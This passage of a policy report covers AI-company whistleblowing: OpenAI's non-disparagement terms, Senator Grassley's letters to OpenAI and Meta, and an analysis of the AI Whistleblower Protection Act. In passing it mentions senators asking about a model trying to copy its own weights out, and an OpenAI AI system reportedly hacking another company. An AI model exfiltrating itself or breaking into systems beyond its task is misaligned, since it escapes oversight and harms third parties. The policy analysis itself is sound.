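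In May 2024, after press coverage, OpenAI released current and former employees from the non-disparagement terms and gave up its right to cancel their equity. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had never used that right. But the threat alone could keep employees quiet, because few would risk that much money to find out whether OpenAI meant it.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on June 4. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted to be free to warn regulators and the public.

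Some OpenAI insiders then turned to securities law. They filed a complaint with the SEC and followed it with a July 1 letter to its chairman, Gary Gensler. Since 2011 an SEC rule has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged, among other things, that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The rule fits that complaint well but not the concerns in the open letter, because it does not protect an engineer who wants to tell another agency that a model is dangerous.

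The whistleblowers also gave the Gensler letter to Grassley, whose office shared it with the Associated Press. *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the AP story carried by ABC News, quotes Grassley as saying that OpenAI's agreements "must change". His staff spoke with the company on July 19 and July 29 and asked for records.

On August 1 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. He cited the *Washington Post*'s reporting that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May, and he asked three questions, with answers due on August 15:

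1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question is the cleverest, because employees should not need permission to talk to the government. Any requests for permission would have shown that some employees thought they needed it. An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret, since people who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to ask for permission.

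OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the *Washington Post*, in a story reprinted by the Portland Press Herald, that company policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. She added that OpenAI had updated its documents after dropping the non-disparagement terms in May. Her response partly answers Grassley's first question, but it does not provide the copies he wanted or address his other two questions. Grassley's spokesperson said that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested in July. OpenAI also denied cutting corners on safety testing.

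No formal reply to Grassley appears to be public, and the SEC does not seem to have announced any action on the complaint. The SEC's silence means little, because the agency keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without comment.

### Meta and the people who talked to the Senate

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to arbitration over a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving and won an order that stopped her from promoting the book. Meta called the book false and defamatory and said it had fired her in 2017 for poor performance.

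Grassley wrote to Meta on April 14, 2025, about reported efforts to silence her. He repeated two questions he had asked OpenAI, about how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities or Congress and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Fifteen months later he wrote that Meta had still not fully answered.

By then Wynn-Williams had sued. In her complaint of June 25, 2026, she alleges that Meta sent someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales. She accuses the company of making an example of her to deter other whistleblowers (Cooper, 2026, *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*).

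Grassley's second letter, dated July 22, 2026, concerned two people who had helped his committee. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge studied how people used Meta's virtual reality products and wearable devices. In May 2025, they and four former employees gave Congress documents and statements alleging that Meta suppressed research into risks to children. Two of the six testified at a Senate hearing that September. DeFriez and Sevedge stayed anonymous, and Meta dismissed both in 2026.

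Their lawyers described their case in a letter that Grassley (2026) attached to his own. In September 2025 DeFriez shared a *Washington Post* article about the disclosures on Meta's internal network, and the human resources department deleted the post. His manager told him the department had been monitoring him for seven months. He took medical leave, and on January 13, soon after his return, Meta told him a reorganization had eliminated his job. Sevedge lost his on May 20, the day he was due to leave on a work trip. According to the lawyers, both had excellent reviews and each was the only person on his team to lose his job.

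If Meta did single out two strong performers, its explanation looks weak. It is harder to tell whether the people who dismissed the pair knew what they had told Congress. The lawyers argue that Meta could have worked this out from details in the published statements, records of who had opened which files, and codes on documents that identified the employee who opened them. They also point out that in November 2025 Meta asked one of the public witnesses who the anonymous pair were, and tried again while cross-examining him at a trial in February.

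That is good evidence that Meta wanted to identify them, but weaker evidence that it had succeeded by January. The lawyers' account of DeFriez also allows for another motive, since his manager attributed the monitoring to his complaints about censorship inside the company. Under a contributing factor test, a second motive would not clear Meta. Sarbanes-Oxley uses that test, but it would not cover a warning that was only about children's safety.

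Grassley asked Meta to respond to each allegation and to say whether it had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) gives the deadline as August 4, but the PDF of the letter gives August 5. No reply from Meta appears to be public, so the only account of why it dismissed people comes from their lawyers.

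### Spies and whistleblowers

Three months before that letter, on April 29, 2026, Grassley and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Meta and eight other companies about Chinese espionage and asked how they watched their employees. The other companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators were most worried about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

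*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) contains nine questions, with answers due by May 26. The senators asked how each company vets its staff and detects insider threats, how many people can access the model weights, and how many Chinese nationals it employs. They also asked whether the company would tell the government about a theft, or about a model that tried to copy its own weights out. The companies' answers, if they sent any, do not appear to be public.

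The concern is reasonable, since a jury had convicted a former Google employee earlier in 2026 of stealing information about the company's AI work. But the methods that catch spies also catch whistleblowers, because a log of who opened a file looks the same whether the employee means to send it to the Chinese government or to the Senate Judiciary Committee. DeFriez and Sevedge gave Congress large numbers of internal documents, which a system for detecting insider threats should notice. In his July letter, Grassley included a report that Meta had built a team to "hunt for insider threats" among his concerns about the company.

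The two positions are compatible if a company treats model weights differently from other information. Weights are enormous files that few people need to handle, and no whistleblower has to copy them to show that a safety test went badly. A company could guard the weights strictly and still forbid its security staff to search for people who had spoken to Congress. None of the nine questions covered this issue, so a company could have answered them all without considering whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report security gaps, including those that worried Grassley and Banks.

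OpenAI faced a dispute of this kind in fall 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. They say the company punished them for speaking up about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

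Grassley does not appear to have published a letter about the firings, or any letter to an AI company since July. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen had written to OpenAI separately after one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

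### What the letters obtained

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the fullest public answer to any of Grassley's letters to AI companies, though on a different subject. On April 8, 2026, he wrote to eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports to the national tip line for child sexual exploitation. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Amazon, X.AI Pressed by Key Senator on Child Exploitation* (2026) names the others as Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Snap, Discord, Roblox and Grindr. The center that runs the tip line had told him that millions of reports lacked data the police needed, such as a suspect's location.

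Fernández (2026) replied for xAI on the day of the deadline. The company had sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and 127,000 in less than four months of 2026. After the center complained about missing details in late 2025, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. The company now included names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers where it had them, along with internet addresses that help locate a user.

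Those facts are useful, but xAI had finished resubmitting the reports by January 10, three months before Grassley wrote. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms more than two months before his letter to Altman. In both cases, pressure from others had already brought about the change, and Grassley's letter got the company to describe it publicly. His letters to Meta have not led the company to publicly describe any such change.

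A company can legally ignore a senator's letter, but it can commit a crime by knowingly giving false information to a committee's investigation. To force a company to hand over documents, a committee has to issue a subpoena. If the company still refuses, the Senate can either ask a federal court to order it to comply or refer the matter to prosecutors as contempt of Congress.

When Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024, he was the senior minority member of the Budget Committee and could not have issued a subpoena on his own. Since January 2025 he has chaired the Judiciary Committee, which can issue subpoenas, so Meta had more reason to take his letters seriously. He does not appear to have used that power to get the answers he says Meta owes him. House members writing without subpoenas have had mixed results too. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered a letter that Casar led in August 2026 about security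 lapses, but according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), neither gave all the information he had asked for.

It would take a law, not just complete answers, to give DeFriez and Sevedge their jobs back or void a contract like Kokotajlo's. Grassley's office has cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason to pass his AI bill.

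## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, its sources and its progress in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) is ten pages long, and about half of it is definitions. Its main rule bans retaliation against whistleblowers, with reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. The bill sets no safety standards for AI companies.

### Who could report, and what

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any person or business in commerce that pays them for work. That includes the privately held AI companies that Sarbanes-Oxley largely leaves out, as well as businesses in other industries that use AI, such as banks and hospitals.

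Workers can report an "AI violation", among other things. The term includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and a failure "to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case that shows why the danger clause matters. An AI company learns from a safety test that its new model can, with some manipulation, plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits, but an employee who reported the results beforehand could not be confident that the company had broken any law. California's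 general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold consider the most important existing protection for workers at leading AI companies, covers only reports of lawbreaking.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, but the words about failing to respond do not. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete the words about failing to respond. It argues that they would require a worker to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

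The first of those worries seems overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the company responded badly. The wording is a bigger problem for the first person to notice a danger. If she tells her manager the same afternoon, the company has had no chance to respond, so it is hard to see what failure she is reporting. Deleting the words would solve this with no obvious downside.

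A worker can also report an "AI security vulnerability", which has no close counterpart in the False Claims Act, the 1989 Act or Sarbanes-Oxley. The term covers any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. The worker does not have to show that the theft would endanger anyone. But technology counts as emerging only if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A warning that spies could copy last year's model might therefore fall outside this clause, even if the model could still do a lot of damage.

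### Where the provisions come from

Most of the bill's other provisions have close relatives in older laws:

| Provision of S. 1792 | Closest earlier law | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Congress, agencies and supervisors | Sarbanes-Oxley | Names the attorney general; does not limit "agency" to federal agencies |
| Labor Department complaint, then a suit after 180 days | Sarbanes-Oxley | Little |
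| Contributing factor test, then clear and convincing evidence | The aviation law of 2000, which took the test from the 1989 Act | Nothing; the bill adopts the aviation rules |
| Substantial and specific danger | The 1989 Act | Adds national security and the failure to respond |
| Double back pay with interest | The 1986 amendments and Dodd-Frank | Available from the Labor Department as well as a court |
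| Time limits of six, three and ten years for a suit | Dodd-Frank, and the 1986 limits for fraud suits | Apply only after a Labor Department complaint |
| No waiver of rights or forced arbitration | Dodd-Frank's addition to Sarbanes-Oxley | Also covers contractors and compulsory mediation |

The bill explicitly borrows only from the aviation law, which it cites by section number. The other rows are based on similar wording, which is decent evidence of where the drafters found their language but not of why they chose it.

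The bill's drafters may not have drawn on each of these laws separately. A 2020 law on money laundering already combined the Labor Department complaint, the 180-day wait and double back pay, in very similar words. *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, compares the procedure with those in Sarbanes-Oxley, auto safety law and the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which protects people who report tax violations. An article in the National Law Review had urged Congress to use the Taxpayer First Act as its model. Grassley sponsored the Senate version of that act.

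The combination favors workers more than either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank does, because someone who had reported a concern only to a manager could still get double back pay.

### An engineer, a senator and a reporter

Suppose the bill has become law. Luis, a security engineer at a private AI company, discovers that hundreds of accounts can download the weights of the company's newest model without approval. He tells his manager. The bill protects that report, and it would also protect a report to the head of security if Luis reasonably believed she could fix the problem.

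Nothing changes, so two weeks later he writes to a senator. The bill would protect this letter too, because the list of recipients includes any member of Congress. Finally, he gives an interview to a newspaper. The list does not include journalists or researchers at other organizations, so the bill would not stop the company from firing him for the interview.

The company fires Luis on June 1, 2027. He can still win, but he must first show that his report to the manager or the senator contributed to the decision, and the timing will help him. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the interview with the reporter alone. If it has always dismissed people who leak to the press, it may well succeed.

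Luis also has only 90 days, until August 30, to file his complaint with the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so the aviation law's deadline applies. OSHA applies the same 90 days under the money laundering law, which also relies on the aviation rules. Sarbanes-Oxley complainants get 180 days only because Congress wrote that number into their statute, and the sponsors of S. 1792 could do the same in one sentence.

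The limits of six, three and ten years apply to the later lawsuit, which Luis can't bring unless he has complained to the department first. If he waits until October to complain, he will probably lose his claim, even though the time limit for the lawsuit would still be years away. The National Whistleblower Center describes the limit for filing a claim as at least three years, which could badly mislead a worker who thought it applied to the first complaint.

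The longer limits are also unclear. The bill bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the key facts. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the two dates. The 1986 fraud law has wording to that effect, but S. 1792 does not. Their reading is still the better one, because if the earlier date controlled, no one could sue more than six years after the retaliation, and the ten-year maximum would have no purpose.

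### Contracts, unpaid testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill and call it the strongest AI whistleblower proposal, but they identify three gaps.

The first concerns agreements that keep people quiet. Under S. 1792, no contract could waive a worker's rights, so a company could not use a nondisclosure agreement to defeat a retaliation claim. But it could still write such agreements, and they could keep employees quiet just as the government forms that Grassley tried to fix could. The SEC's rule makes the agreement itself a violation, even if it silences nobody. The agency brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

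Gitau and colleagues propose similar language for AI companies. They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Some such penalty seems necessary for the ban to work, because a worker who has stayed silent has no retaliation to sue over, and S. 1792 gives no agency the power to punish a company for its contracts. But 1% per violation is very high and would probably give employers a reason to fight a bill they have mostly left alone so far.

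The bill also leaves out people who test an AI company's systems without being paid by the company, such as academics and volunteers who look for ways to make a model misbehave. If the company cuts off their access because it dislikes their findings, the bill gives them no remedy. A paid employee of an outside testing firm would be partly protected. Her own firm could not punish her for telling a regulator about an AI company's weak security, but the AI company could still cut off her access. If she took her concern directly to the AI company's security team, the bill might not protect her even against her own firm, because it covers internal reports only to people who work for her employer.

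The third gap is equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay, with half of it in equity, who spent a year out of work would receive $557,000 in doubled back pay if a court counted only salary, and $1,114,000 if it counted equity too. The higher figure is far from certain because a California court recently held that stock options are not wages, although the bill also allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy".

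Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back equity. That would help someone who had already made a report, but it might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, because refusing to sign an exit agreement is not a protected act under S. 1792. Covering his case would also require the ban on silencing agreements.

Gitau and colleagues list several smaller omissions. The bill does not protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order or one who helps a colleague make a report. It does not mention visas, although an employee who loses her job may also lose the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to keep a worker in her job while her case continues. OSHA could already order this under the aviation rules, but the request is reasonable because OSHA has so rarely found for workers under Sarbanes-Oxley.

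### Rewards, the press and the breadth of the bill

The bill does not give whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually creates rewards only when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. A company that ignores a danger without breaking a law pays no fine, so there is no money to share. AI workers who know of securities violations can already seek an SEC award.

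Luskin would prefer the bill to protect workers who report companies for breaking their own safety rules, as OpenAI allegedly did when it rushed the testing of GPT-4o. The present text protects such a worker only if she reasonably believes that the breach violated federal law, left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed, or exposed the technology to theft. The change would make her decision easier, since checking a written rule is easier than estimating a danger. It might also encourage companies to write vaguer rules.

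Excluding the press is easier to justify. Bullock and Arnold note that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and a published secret is available to every competitor at once. They accept that the bill also excludes watchdog groups and probably does not cover fears of highly speculative harms.

Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise that would protect a public disclosure if official channels had failed or were plainly futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but never if the information was classified. They overstate the case when they call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in American law. The 1989 Act can protect federal employees who speak to the press, as Teresa Chambers's case showed, though such protection would be new for most private workers. The compromise would help Luis, who had tried both his manager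 and a senator, but he would have to guess whether a judge would agree that two weeks was long enough to wait.

Trade secrets can also create legal risk for people who use the approved channels. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to anyone who confidentially tells officials a trade secret to report suspected lawbreaking. That immunity may not cover a report about a danger or weak security, which may involve no lawbreaking, and S. 1792 contains no immunity of its own. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that revealing the secret was unlawful. The sponsors could prevent that argument by extending the 2016 immunity to reports under the bill.

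Employers could fairly complain that the bill defines AI too broadly. Its definition, which Congress first used in the defense bill for 2019, has five alternatives, one of which includes any "set of techniques" designed to approximate a cognitive task. Together with the clause on violations of federal law, this extends the bill far beyond AI laboratories. If a warehouse company used scheduling software that learns from data, and workers lost overtime pay because of it, an employee who reported this might qualify for double back pay under an AI law. But if the definition were narrow, companies could argue that their systems did not count, and an employer has no legitimate interest in punishing the warehouse worker anyway.

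The bill makes an exception for common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map software. The drafters appear to have taken the exception from a law about federal agencies, because the definition that contains it still mentions an "agency business process". The exception may cause disputes now that companies build powerful models into office software.

No employers' organization appears to have published a detailed objection to the bill. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial pushback from industry in June 2025 and plausibly suggested that this was because a company can comply simply by not retaliating. Employers would probably argue, as UBS's side did against Trevor Murray, that such protections make it harder to fire poor performers. That difficulty is real, but employers in aviation, nuclear power and finance already face it.

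### California's law and the Great American AI Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects a much smaller group than S. 1792. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. They can report violations of the act, but a warning about danger must concern a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. S. 1792 has no such threshold. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better for these reasons and still respects employers' legitimate interests.

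SB 53 is stronger on contracts because it forbids companies to adopt or enter into agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. This addresses the first gap that Sayidali and colleagues found in the federal bills. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and Congress could copy both provisions.

S. 1792 would leave state laws like this one in force, but it does not cover reports that a company has broken them. Some of its supporters in Congress also want to override state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors the House version, was the driving force behind a 2025 attempt to do so, according to Bullock and Arnold. Whistleblower groups opposed overriding state AI laws in a letter posted that December by Transparency International U.S. (2025), arguing that states had acted because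 Congress had not.

The draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal, also has whistleblower clauses. According to Sayidali and colleagues, these clauses, like S. 1792, use a reasonable-belief standard, protect reports made inside and outside the company, and ban forced arbitration. The draft has the same three gaps, and Sayidali and colleagues rank it below S. 1792.

### Progress in Congress

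Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The record for the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley does not chair that committee, so he can't put the bill on its agenda. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor and shows no action after the referral.

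Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460. A coalition of 22 groups endorsed the legislation in a letter dated June 10, 2025. That month, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but more than a year later neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

Grassley and Coons then tried to pass the act through the annual defense bill. On June 24, 2026, they submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate version, S. 4784, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", as it did with hundreds of others, which means senators could call it up later. Congress passed both the 2013 protections for contractors' employees and the money laundering law as parts of earlier defense bills.

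Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792 but stronger, because it protects contractors as well as employees. S. 1792 already protects independent contractors, so the amendment would be stronger in this respect only if it covers more people, such as employees of contracting firms.

Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the defense bill in July over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House leaders also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to it. By October 6 the two chambers were working to reconcile their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

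No final text appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists only documents for the House bill. It is not yet clear whether the final text will include the AI amendment. If negotiators leave it out and Congress passes nothing else, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Grassley will have to introduce it again.
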